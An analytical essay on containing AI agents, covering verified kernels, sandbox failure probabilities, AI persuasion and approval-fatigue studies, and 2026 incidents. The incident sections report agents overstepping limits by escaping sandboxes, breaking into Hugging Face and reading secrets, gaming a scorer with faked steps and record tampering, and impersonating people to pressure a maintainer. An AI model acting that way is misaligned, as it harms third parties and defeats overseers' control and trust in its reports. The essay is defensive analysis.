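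Klein and colleagues spent 11 person-years verifying the 8,700 lines of seL4. At that rate, verifying Firecracker would take about 63 person-years, and verifying ten million lines of Linux would take about 12,600. These figures are probably too low because the parts of a kernel interact. When they once added a feature that made up less than 5% of seL4's code, repairing the proof took 17% of the original effort. They had also designed seL4 to be easy to verify, whereas Linux was not designed for verification.

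An operator doesn't have to verify Linux to use it safely. Murray and colleagues describe running a complete Linux system inside one seL4 partition, a section of the machine that the kernel keeps separate from the others. An agent could use its normal tools there, and if it exploited a flaw in that copy of Linux, it would gain only the partition's permissions.

A useful agent, however, has to affect something outside its partition, so the operator also has to trust the network driver, the program that adds passwords to outgoing requests, and whatever decides which requests to approve. If one of these lets through a request it should refuse, seL4 will still deliver it. A perfect kernel would not have prevented the failures in Anthropic's products either, because they came from components outside the standard isolation software. Verifying the surrounding programs is possible in principle, but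 they change more often than a kernel, and it is harder to specify what they should refuse.

Engineers also have little experience with seL4 in the settings where companies run agents. They have used it mostly in devices such as vehicles and satellites, where the set of programs seldom changes. One speaker at the 2026 summit described its use on large servers as underexplored and presented a prototype that can create and remove isolated applications while the system runs.

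### Whether AI makes the proofs cheaper

The work needed to prove software correct may be shrinking quickly. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes how AI agents wrote the proofs used to verify xv6, a small teaching operating system with 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. The project took 102 days, including building the framework. Even if both researchers had worked on nothing else, that would be about seven person-months, compared with 11 person-years for the proofs specific to seL4.

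Their proof also covers several things that the seL4 proofs leave out. It starts from the compiled program and includes the start-up code, the assembly code, devices that write to memory, and several processor cores running at once. It covers a case close to that of an AI agent, in which a user runs an arbitrary, unverified program in a sandbox. Such a program can't corrupt the kernel, and can change only files that it received access to when it started. However, the proof doesn't cover leaks from one program to another, as seL4's confidentiality result does.

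The agents produced 1.6 million lines of proof, or about 240 for every line of the operating system, compared with 23 for seL4. A separate program checks the proof, so nobody has to read it. People still had to plan the work in detail and design the intermediate specifications, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as the paper. They also have to check that the final theorem states the property they want and that the description of the hardware is right. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the standard formal description of the processor, which the proof relies on.

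Two other results concern seL4 itself. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) reports that a small language model proved 51.67% of 660 important seL4 theorems, compared with 27.06% for earlier work. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* describes a system that combines a language model with conventional proof tools and proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in another seL4 test set. In both cases, people had already worked out which theorems to prove, which was a large part of the original job. In the first and longest stage of the seL4 proof, 80% of the effort went into finding and proving invariants, facts about the kernel's data that must always remain true. The xv6 project is better evidence that AI can help with the whole task, though it is a single project by two operating systems experts.

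A correct proof can also establish less than people assume. Lean (2026), the project behind a programming language and proof checker, reports that an AI converted the zlib compression library into its language and proved it correct. The theorem it displays is that compressing data and then decompressing the result returns the original data, provided they fit within a size limit. This is useful, but it doesn't cover decompressing files that the program didn't compress. Malicious input matters most for an enforcement layer, so its theorem has to cover every request an agent could make.

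### What AI models can do against unproved software

Most agents still run behind software that nobody has proved correct. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network to measure how well models can attack such software. An attacker needs 32 steps to gain full control of the network. In April 2026, the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in three of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the result applies best to poorly defended networks.

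The institute also estimates the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete on their own, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it revised the figure to 4.7 months, and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reported that the newest models were ahead of even that trend. The length would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and nearly sixfold at the second. A sandbox that withstood last year's models will therefore face much more capable ones next year.

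On 1 September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model, as Critical in cybersecurity, the top level in its rules for dangerous capabilities. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach that level. The 2025 version of the rules reserves it for models that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The classification is OpenAI's own judgement. It is a reason not to assume that ordinary enforcement software will withstand such a model, but it doesn't imply that the model can break a verified kernel.

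The institute has also tested whether models stay within the scope of a task. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) that a pre-release version of Astra attacked targets outside its scope in 29.2% of runs, without being asked to. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. The tests were simulated, with OpenAI's filters for dangerous cyber activity switched off, so the rate for customers could be very different. At these rates, if runs are independent, the chance of at least one such attack in ten runs is 97% for Astra and 48% for Sol. An operator who runs thousands of agents would have to plan for attempts to exceed their limits, even if most runs were harmless.

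Schneier (2026) concluded in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* that an ordinary virtual machine won't contain an AI agent.

### Many attempts and several layers

If each attempt to break the enforcement layer succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, then the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If $p$ is one in 10,000, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 10% over 1,000 attempts and about 63% over 10,000. A group of 1,000 agents would reach 10,000 attempts by making ten each. To keep the overall risk at 1% over that many attempts, the operator would need $p$ to be about one in a million.

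Assuming that attempts are independent, however, can make the estimated risk too low or too high. An agent that learns from its failures will do better on later attempts than on the first, but if there is no flaw to find, trying again doesn't help. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a sandbox has a flaw within the model's ability, and that each attempt has a 1% chance of finding the flaw if it exists. The first attempt still succeeds once in 10,000 times, so one test run can't distinguish this case from one with independent attempts. But the chance of success in 10,000 attempts is now only 1%, because 99 sandboxes in 100 have no such flaw. If the operator uses the same sandbox everywhere, however, a flaw in it exposes every agent's sandbox at once. Proofs matter because they lower the chance that a flaw exists, whereas limits on the number of attempts only lower the chance of finding it.

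Detecting failed attempts also helps. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding, and each failure has a 1% chance of alerting someone who shuts the agent down permanently. This monitoring cuts the chance that an agent with unlimited attempts ever succeeds from near certainty to about 1%. Even poor monitoring therefore adds a lot to a good sandbox. But this works only if the agent has to practise on the real system. If it can study a copy of the software elsewhere, its failures alert nobody, and it may need only one attempt on the real system. Much enforcement software is open source, so a capable agent may know its code well.

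Operators also combine several layers, such as a container inside a virtual machine behind a network filter. If three layers each fail once in 100 times and fail independently, all three fail together once in a million times:

$$0.01^3 = 0.000001.$$

Now suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance of a single flaw that would defeat all three layers. The total risk is then just over one in 1,000, a thousand times higher than in the first calculation. Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would barely reduce the total risk.

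Layers of enforcement software could fail together if they share a Linux kernel, a processor or an administrator's account, or if one team made the same mistake in configuring all of them. Replacing or verifying the shared part would therefore reduce the risk more than adding another barrier on top. This is a reason to put a small verified kernel underneath the other layers, although they would still share the hardware.

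### Whether defenders can find the flaws first

Defenders can also use AI models to look for flaws. They have some advantages over an agent in a sandbox, since they can read all the code, search for as long as they like before the agent starts, and postpone the deployment if they find something serious. *Combining Agentic AI and Lightweight Formal Methods To Find Bugs* (2026) describes how an AI agent found four substantial, previously unknown bugs in pKVM, the software that separates virtual machines on Android phones. The agent wrote formal specifications of how pKVM should behave and used them to find the bugs, some of which could have let data leak from a virtual machine or corrupted pKVM itself. The results are preliminary but encouraging, because this kind of software confines agents.

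A search has to find every exploitable flaw, not just most of them. Suppose a program has 20 such flaws and a search finds each one with a probability of 90%. The chance that it finds all 20 is only 12%. An equally good, fully independent second search would raise this to 82%. In practice, a second search by the same model would help less, because a model tends to miss the same kinds of flaw each time. This is less of a problem if the hostile agent runs on the same model, because it will probably miss them too. A newer model may find them, so the search has to be repeated with each new model before that model runs as an agent behind the same software.

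Repairs also take time, because a flaw remains usable until somebody has written a correction, tested it and installed it on every machine. A well-organised AI company that runs its own sandboxes can do this within hours, but a hospital with old equipment may need months. In *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, Galois argues that defenders should prove critical software correct instead of finding bugs faster. Galois sells such proofs, so it has an interest in the conclusion. Still, a proof removes whole classes of flaw at once, including flaws no model has yet found.

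Proofs can also slow down repairs and improvements. On seL4, small optimisations that took a day to write took two or three days to verify. A new feature that interacted with many others could take a person-year. If AI greatly reduces this effort, as the xv6 project suggests, the delay will matter less.

*Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* calls it foolish to hope that AI will simply rewrite the world's software in verified form, because nobody has written down what most existing programs are supposed to do. Much of that knowledge is scattered across old emails and discussions, or is missing. This objection is convincing for an office suite or a web browser, but weaker for the core of an enforcement layer, which has a narrow job that people can specify, as they did for seL4.

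If the model that searches for flaws is itself scheming, it could find a flaw in its own sandbox and report that it had found nothing, and its operators would have no easy way to tell. A proof gives it much less room to deceive them, because a small, independent program checks every step and will reject a false one whoever wrote it. The model could still try to get a weaker theorem accepted, perhaps one with an assumption that doesn't hold on the real machine. People therefore need to write the theorem and its assumptions, or at least check every line of them, even if the model writes the millions of lines of proof.

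## Studies of whether an AI can persuade people with more authority

Even flawless enforcement software will give an agent a new permission if an administrator tells it to. An agent that lacks a permission can therefore try to get someone who has it to grant it, or to use it on the agent's behalf. An operator can count how many people would have to cooperate, but a high count is reassuring only if those people are hard to persuade.

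### The AI-box games

The objection that an AI could talk its way out of confinement goes back at least to 2002, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, tried to demonstrate it. People kept telling him that programmers could lock an AI inside sealed hardware and talk to it only by text. He replied that an AI smarter than any human would persuade someone to release it. When they said they couldn't imagine giving in, he offered to play the AI himself. The other player, called the gatekeeper, had to chat with him for at least two hours. The first gatekeeper would win $10 for not letting him out, and the second would win $20.

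By his own account, Yudkowsky won both games. He later played three more for larger stakes, winning the first and losing the other two. Other people's results have also varied. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* is one player's account of two wins as the AI, and *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* is a gatekeeper's account of losing. *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* describes a loss to a gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting.

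These games prove little, and Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". The main problem is that both players promise never to reveal what they said. Yudkowsky wanted to stop sceptics from reading the winning argument and deciding that it wouldn't have worked on them. But the secrecy also prevents anyone from finding out why a gatekeeper gave in, or whether the same approach might work on an administrator whose job was at stake. Players can also leave a game unreported, so nobody knows how often the AI side has lost.

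The rules he wrote after the second game also remove most of the defences a company would use. The gatekeeper must decide without consulting friends or a committee. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can announce that the week has passed. One reader of the frustrated player's account objected that with a real AI he would sleep on the decision and ask some other smart people.

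In other respects the game is harder for the AI than real life would be. The gatekeeper has to release it knowingly, so a trick doesn't count, and the AI can't look for someone more careless. Yudkowsky notes that where security is lax, a real AI might only need to persuade a night janitor with a phone. If the players' reports are honest, some people who were sure they would never give in did so within hours to a human playing the AI.

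### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides much better evidence about how persuasive AI is in general. It reports four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. Several of the researchers are based at the UK AI Security Institute, which supported the work.

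In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with either a human or an AI, and rated it again. Software chose the partner at random, and the researchers did not tell participants which kind they had. The typical chat lasted 14 minutes. The researchers told the AI models to supply a lot of information, the strategy that had worked best in earlier experiments. They compared the final ratings with those of people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

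The AI models shifted opinions by about 13 points on average, more than any group of humans did.

| Human persuaders | Help and incentives | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | £10 bonus for the best tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | Prizes of up to £1,000, three hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
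| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | Same prizes, about eight paid hours of research, choice of topics | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Same prizes, topics a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier chats. The debaters trailed the AI models in the same experiment by 6.0 points before the coaching and by 4.1 points after it. Their own improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

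The AI lost its lead only when the researchers held it to roughly human length and speed, at which point it did no better than the coached debaters. It normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in 95 seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues think the amount of information explains the result. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted the shift in opinion very well, and better than the number of *accurate* claims did. Participants were almost completely unable to tell which partners were making false claims.

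In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after chatting with an AI or with one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the chats about policy, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Participants from the fourth experiment got another £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave.

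### From changing an opinion to breaking a procedure

Nobody can convert a shift of 13 points into the probability that an administrator will give an agent a forbidden credential. An administrator who does that breaks a rule, may have to explain herself to colleagues, and could lose her job. But the participants risked nothing by changing their minds about a policy, and the donors gave away pennies they had only just received. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite earlier research in which an AI's effect on attitudes didn't predict its effect on behaviour, and in which conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to take political action.

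Some of the differences favour the agent, however. A political campaign has to move thousands of people, but an agent may need to persuade only one person and can often choose whom to ask. It may succeed without changing her values, just by reporting that last night's backup failed because its account can't read a certain server, which sounds like the requests she grants every day. It can attach logs and a long technical explanation, and she may be no better than the participants at spotting a false claim among 37.

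It is also less reassuring here that the effect fades, because someone persuaded for only an afternoon can still grant a permission that remains until someone removes it. Operators can make every new permission expire unless someone renews it.

### Phishing tests and permission prompts

Phishing tests come closer to the case of the administrator, because they measure whether employees do something that their employer has warned them against. A phishing message is meant to trick the reader into opening a harmful link or revealing a password. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed a trial at UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. The trial sent 19,789 employees a harmless imitation phishing message each month for eight months. Those who clicked the link saw either training material or, in the control group, an error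 page.

On average, the trained groups clicked only 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group, perhaps partly because more than half of the training sessions after a click ended within ten seconds. Employees who had recently taken the annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long ago. The wording of the email mattered far more than the training. A message about the recipient's Outlook password drew clicks from 1.8% of recipients, while one about vacation policy drew clicks from 30.8%.

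About one employee in ten clicked a link in a typical test, but 56% clicked at least once over the eight months. The second figure matters more for an agent that works at a company for a year and can wait for a careless moment. Still, clicking a link is a much smaller mistake than handing over a password or granting a permission, and the hospital had set its email filters to let these messages through. But thousands of people received the same message each time, and an agent could write a different one for every employee.

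Claude Code users approve 97% of the tool's requests for permission to act, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Because nearly all of those requests could be harmless, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving this request did nothing. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

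These testers approved dangerous commands out of habit, although nobody had tried to persuade them. NVIDIA warned about this habit, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". A hostile agent might therefore do better by sending many routine requests than by making one persuasive argument.

The testers may have been less careful in a test environment than they would be with their own code. Anthropic also had a reason to publish the result, since it was replacing most of these requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that people can pay attention when a question seems important. Some of those users probably just wanted a different design, so this doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous plan.

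### An agent that pressed a stranger for approval

In July 2026, an agent tried to persuade a real person to approve something harmful. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing seven models on security exercises in simulated networks. Each agent ran in a virtual machine with open internet access. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone.

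AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These rates are hard to generalise because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort, and later agents reused accounts that an earlier one left behind.

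In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and then posed as several invented people to press one maintainer for approval, who refused. The institute noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. No agent tried to break out of its virtual machine, and the institute has found no harm from the runs.

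AISI is unsure when the agent realised that it was dealing with real people. In some runs, a faulty task description led agents to believe that they couldn't solve the exercise within the rules, though other agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. AISI never told the agent to deceive anyone, so agents may try deception without anyone suggesting it. But one refusal is very weak evidence of how often such attempts would succeed. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

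The maintainer may also have had an easier decision than an employee would, because the invented people were strangers who wanted something. An employee works with her company's agent every day and usually has good reason to believe it.

### How well procedures hold

Companies can depend less on any one person's judgement, for example by requiring two people to approve a request. How much this helps depends on who chooses the two people. Suppose a company has ten administrators and each has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a certain request, about the share of hospital employees who clicked in a typical test. If they decide independently, the agent's chances are as follows.

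| Rule | Chance of approval |
|---|---|
| One administrator, chosen by the company | 10% |
| Any one of the ten, and the agent may ask them all | 65% |
| Two administrators, chosen by the company | 1% |
| Any two of the ten, and the agent may ask them all | 26% |

In this example, two approvers chosen by the requester are therefore a weaker safeguard than one chosen by the company. The company can prevent the requester from trying different people until two agree by assigning the approvers itself and treating one refusal as final. The refusal has to apply even if the same request comes from someone else, because the agent in AISI's tests considered returning under another identity after someone publicly challenged it. The agent also invented people, which is a reason to verify that the two approving accounts belong to two real employees.

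Two approvers are unlikely to be fully independent, especially if they read the same misleading report. In Anthropic's experiment, even people and software tended to miss the same dangerous commands. The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands overall, but only six (5%) of the 116 that the automatic check missed. Even if two tired approvers were independent and each caught 13.6% of dangerous requests, together they would catch only about 25%. Two-person approval is probably best kept for a few important actions, so that the approvers don't get used to saying yes.

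Yudkowsky suggested a game that would test this defence better than the original did. The AI would face a committee whose members could release it only if they all agreed, but it could talk to each of them in secret. He never ran it, because he thought it would take too long.

Some defences work even when the agent has completely convinced an employee. Ho and colleagues recommend hardware login devices and password managers that fill in a password only on the correct site. If an employee believes a fake login page is real, the password manager will still leave the box empty because the page's address doesn't match the saved one. A physical device is better because she can't send it to anyone in a chat message. These defences protect against an agent stealing her login, but not against one that persuades her to log in normally and grant the permission herself.

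For that case, a company can remove her discretion, for example by deciding that no agent ever gets a production credential and giving its administrators no way to make an exception. Claude Code's automatic check includes a weaker version of this. It is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to outsiders, whatever the user says, but the user can leave automatic mode or run the command personally. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point switched off permission checks or told the tool to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

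A rule without exceptions can also prolong an outage. If a fault occurs overnight and only the agent understands it, the company may have to leave its service down until a person can fix it. Someone must also be able to change the rule eventually. It helps if that person rarely deals with the agent and can't change the rule quickly, because the agent then has little chance to persuade them.

The last defence is to limit contact between the agent and the people who hold important permissions. The slowed-down AI gives a rough idea of what shorter messages can achieve: they removed about 30% of its effect on opinions but left it as persuasive as a coached champion debater. That reduction is worthwhile but offers little reassurance. Letting the agent submit only a form with fixed entries, like the forms that limit what agents can tell each other, would probably be more effective. An administrator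 who sees "read access, backup server, two hours" has no argument to resist, but she also has less information for judging whether an unusual request makes sense.

### When ordinary work does the persuading

An agent also influences decisions about its own permissions by doing its job. Suppose the bug-fixing agent writes an accurate outage report, which says that engineers took six hours to install a fix the agent had found in ten minutes. The manager may well conclude that the agent should have production access, even though the report never suggests this. Forms and login devices don't help, because the agent hasn't asked for anything. The company could stop the agent from writing outage reports, but it may have bought the agent partly to get them.

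Agents also give technical advice that determines who gets access. An employee at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. An automatic check caught the mismatch. Anthropic doesn't suggest that Claude had a hidden purpose, but a hostile model could do the same thing deliberately, and a busy approver might not know what the role's name meant.

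Companies also rely on AI when they decide how closely to supervise it. One of Anthropic's arguments for automatic mode was that serious unrequested harm appeared in 2.4% of flagged sessions that used it, compared with 6.3% of flagged sessions in which people approved each action. An AI model graded the harm. There is no sign that it graded the sessions wrongly, and people could hardly have read them all. But if a model grading such evidence were hostile, it could influence how every other agent is supervised without speaking to an administrator.

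The persuasion experiments don't measure the influence an agent could gain over an employee who may read its work for years, because their participants met a stranger for only 15 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues say that researchers still need to test whether repeated conversations make the effects last or grow. They also warn that misaligned AI systems could use persuasion to influence the people who audit them.

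A company can base permission decisions on evidence that the agent didn't produce. It might take the length of an outage from the monitoring system and ask an engineer who doesn't work with the agent whether wider access would have helped. This would expose a false report, but not a scheming model that does honest work until people trust it. To guard against that, the company would have to decide in advance how much harm it could tolerate from any agent, and refuse permissions that would allow more, however good the agent's record is.

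## What the incidents of 2026 show

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped the environment meant to confine them and broke into Hugging Face. This is the best-documented case of capable agents working against real permission limits. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, the same day as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

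### The limits OpenAI had set

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into a piece of software using one particular flaw. To pass, an agent has to retrieve a hidden code called a flag. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, with no direct access to the internet or to other agents. The agents still needed software packages, so OpenAI let the sandboxes contact an internal service that fetched packages from outside for them.

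Each agent was formally permitted only to run programs in its sandbox, attack its assigned target and request packages. The package service, which a great many agents used at once, had an internet connection that the agents lacked, so it was a deputy with more authority than the agents instructing it.

### From the package service to Hugging Face

The trouble began in May, during training. Some tasks depended on files that the agents couldn't reach, which OpenAI says it hadn't intended. On 12 May, one agent left a note in the package service asking whether any other agent had the file it needed. Others found the note and added their own. The agents built this message board without exploiting any flaw, because the shared credential OpenAI had given them for the service allowed them to leave notes as well as fetch packages.

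By 26 May, agents had also found a flaw in the package service and used it to reach the internet. On 26 June, they exploited another flaw to give the shared credential administrator rights. Their activity eventually crashed the service, and OpenAI took it offline on 5 July. Engineers rebuilt it, removed the shared credential from new runs and restricted the requests agents could make.

The rebuilt service came online early on 6 July. Within 48 hours, agents had again reached the internet through it, using a previously unknown flaw. They also set up a new message board. According to METR, this board needed only the minimal permissions for installing packages, so OpenAI could not have prevented it just by limiting the agents' permissions to what the job required.

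On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. The next day, agents ran their own code inside Hugging Face's production systems. By 13 July, they had run code on 41 production workers, which process datasets that users upload. They had also taken full control of at least one production machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single worker to administrator-level access across several clusters, or groups of machines managed together, in less than 13 hours.

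Agents then broke further into OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July, they gained administrator-level control of part of its cloud infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets. These included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

### Which limits held

| Limit | What it was meant to stop | Did it hold? | What followed |
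|---|---|---|---|
| Block on direct internet access | Agents contacting outside systems | Yes, when an agent tried it on 9 July | The agent went out through the package service instead |
| Package service as a controlled exit | Open-ended internet use | No | Agents reached the internet in May and again from 8 July |
| Shared credential for the package service | Any use except fetching packages | No, although the credential worked as issued | Agents built a message board, and later exploited a flaw to gain administrator access |
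| Separate sandbox for each agent | Agents affecting one another or the machine underneath | No | Agents pooled their discoveries, and at least two took control of the virtual machine around their sandbox |
| Repairs of 5 and 6 July | A repeat of June's break-in | Only briefly | Agents were back on the internet by 8 July and had administrator access again by 13 July |
| Narrow credential of one Hugging Face machine | Access to other machines and to stored secrets | Yes | The agent holding it could read only about that machine and its own worker |
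| Isolation at Modal, a cloud company | A break-in at one customer spreading to the platform | Yes, according to Modal | Agents used that customer's container as a base for the attack |

An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol broke into a worker and obtained a narrow credential. The agent then tried to list other parts of the system and read stored secrets, but the system refused. This is the best evidence for least privilege in the episode, because the agent's skill and persistence made no difference, as the permission argument predicts.

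But other agents held broader credentials. On another worker, an agent running an unreleased research model found one that led to Hugging Face's access-management tool. That tool showed the agent about 54 connected destinations and gave it administrator-level read access to a cluster. The narrow credential contained the agent that held it but did little to contain the group. The potential damage to a company depends on the broadest credential that any of the agents can reach, even if most of the others are narrow.

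The block on direct internet access also worked as intended. The agent that tested it had already taken control of its sandbox's virtual machine, but the block held because OpenAI enforced it outside that machine. However, it didn't protect anyone, because the agents had another way out.

### Why the number of agents mattered

METR counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board between 8 and 13 July. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so at most about 6% used the board.

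Sharing greatly increased the value of each discovery. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a working credential for some outside system. If the agents can't communicate, an average of only 1.2 will have one. There is a 70% chance that at least one agent finds a credential, and if the agents can communicate, all 1,200 can then use it, which raises the average number with access to about 840.

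The agents also divided up the work. METR estimates that a single coordinating agent sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn something. For example, several left behind small programs that reported to the board how the scoring software behaved. An agent normally stops running once it submits its answer, before such a report arrives, so a lone agent could not have learned anything this way.

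Permission limits played little part in ending the attack. Early on 12 July, many of the agents on the board stopped running at the same moment, including all the main coordinators METR identified. METR doesn't know why, but suspects an outside process ended them. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### The warnings that OpenAI missed

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed that agents were on the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package service to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue.

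The crash triggered another alert on 5 July. This time, responders found an unauthorised account and signs that someone had gained administrator-level control of the package service. They made the repairs described above, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detection and response didn't recognise the message board's significance. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

The June alert came 14 days before agents first ran code at Hugging Face, and the July alert came six days before. The software engineer Alderson argues that the most important control worked perfectly on 27 June, because the alert sounded and the responders correctly identified what was happening. He adds that the run then continued.

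Even when OpenAI acted, it was slower than the agents. The alert on 19 July came at 12:03, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents were reading the 956 secrets at 14:43, which was 2 hours and 40 minutes after the alert. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

OpenAI has since set much shorter deadlines. Its monitoring system should notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. On 19 July, a delay of an hour would have been short enough to stop the agents before they read the secrets. But the deadlines would only help if staff took the alert more seriously than they did on 27 June.

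### What the agents were after

OpenAI says its agents were trying to cheat by finding the test's solutions online. METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked, because many of them already believed their tasks were impossible.

The agents had good reason to believe this. Of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's internal tests, 198 have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Within hours, the agents worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and thought the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. They therefore looked for ways to deceive it, and broke into Hugging Face hoping that data there would help. OpenAI wasn't running such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they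 already had.

The agents were sometimes deceptive. About 7% of the records that METR examined contained faked steps, all of them small experiments. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their own records. In every case METR saw, the agent's written reasoning was about fooling the automatic scorer, not the people at OpenAI. METR also found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their assignment, but joined because they thought it would help their peers.

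This is serious misconduct, but it doesn't establish that the agents were scheming. METR's evidence about their reasoning is also weakened because the records were so long that the investigators had to leave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators didn't catch the model lying, but say they can't rule that out.

### Anthropic's breaches, where no limit stood in the way

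On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into real organisations during security tests. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, an opinion piece by a manager at the security company Forescout, contrasts such cases with OpenAI's. The models had been told they were working in a simulation, but configuration errors had left a route to the internet open.

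The Hindustan Times describes three incidents. Opus 4.7 reached a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts before stopping. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which real systems then installed. Anthropic later added a fourth case, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abort, failed, and then read a stranger's personal information.

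Anthropic believed that the set of permitted actions, $P$, contained nothing outside the simulation, but the software also allowed access to much of the internet. The bound on harm still applied to this larger set of actions, but nobody had calculated it. The breaches show how easily an ordinary mistake can break the argument's first premise, that the enforcement layer checks every action. They provide no evidence about whether a capable model can defeat a network block, because the software allowed the access.

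This mistake is easy to detect. Before a test starts, a program inside the sandbox can try to contact an outside address, and the operator can cancel the test if the connection succeeds. The same check would have falsely reassured OpenAI, because its network blocked direct connections.

With no limit in place, only the models' own judgement restrained them, and it did so inconsistently. The research model that backed off did so only after it had caused harm.

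### Disclosures from the autumn

OpenAI's repairs after July didn't end its problems. On 20 September, a research model in training got limited internet access through a gap in the network's configuration. *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's policy statement of 18 November 2026, describes the event. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the statement, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

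The statement also says the Hugging Face intrusion showed that sandboxes alone can't contain highly capable models. The environments where OpenAI trains its frontier models will no longer have live internet access. A new control can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but in July most of the delay came before anyone gave the order.

These strict limits apply mainly to training. Once OpenAI's employees start using a model, they can give it access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. IT之家 reports that the company then relies more on alignment, system-level safeguards and live monitoring. So even after July, OpenAI does not expect permission limits to be the main safeguard once employees are using a model.

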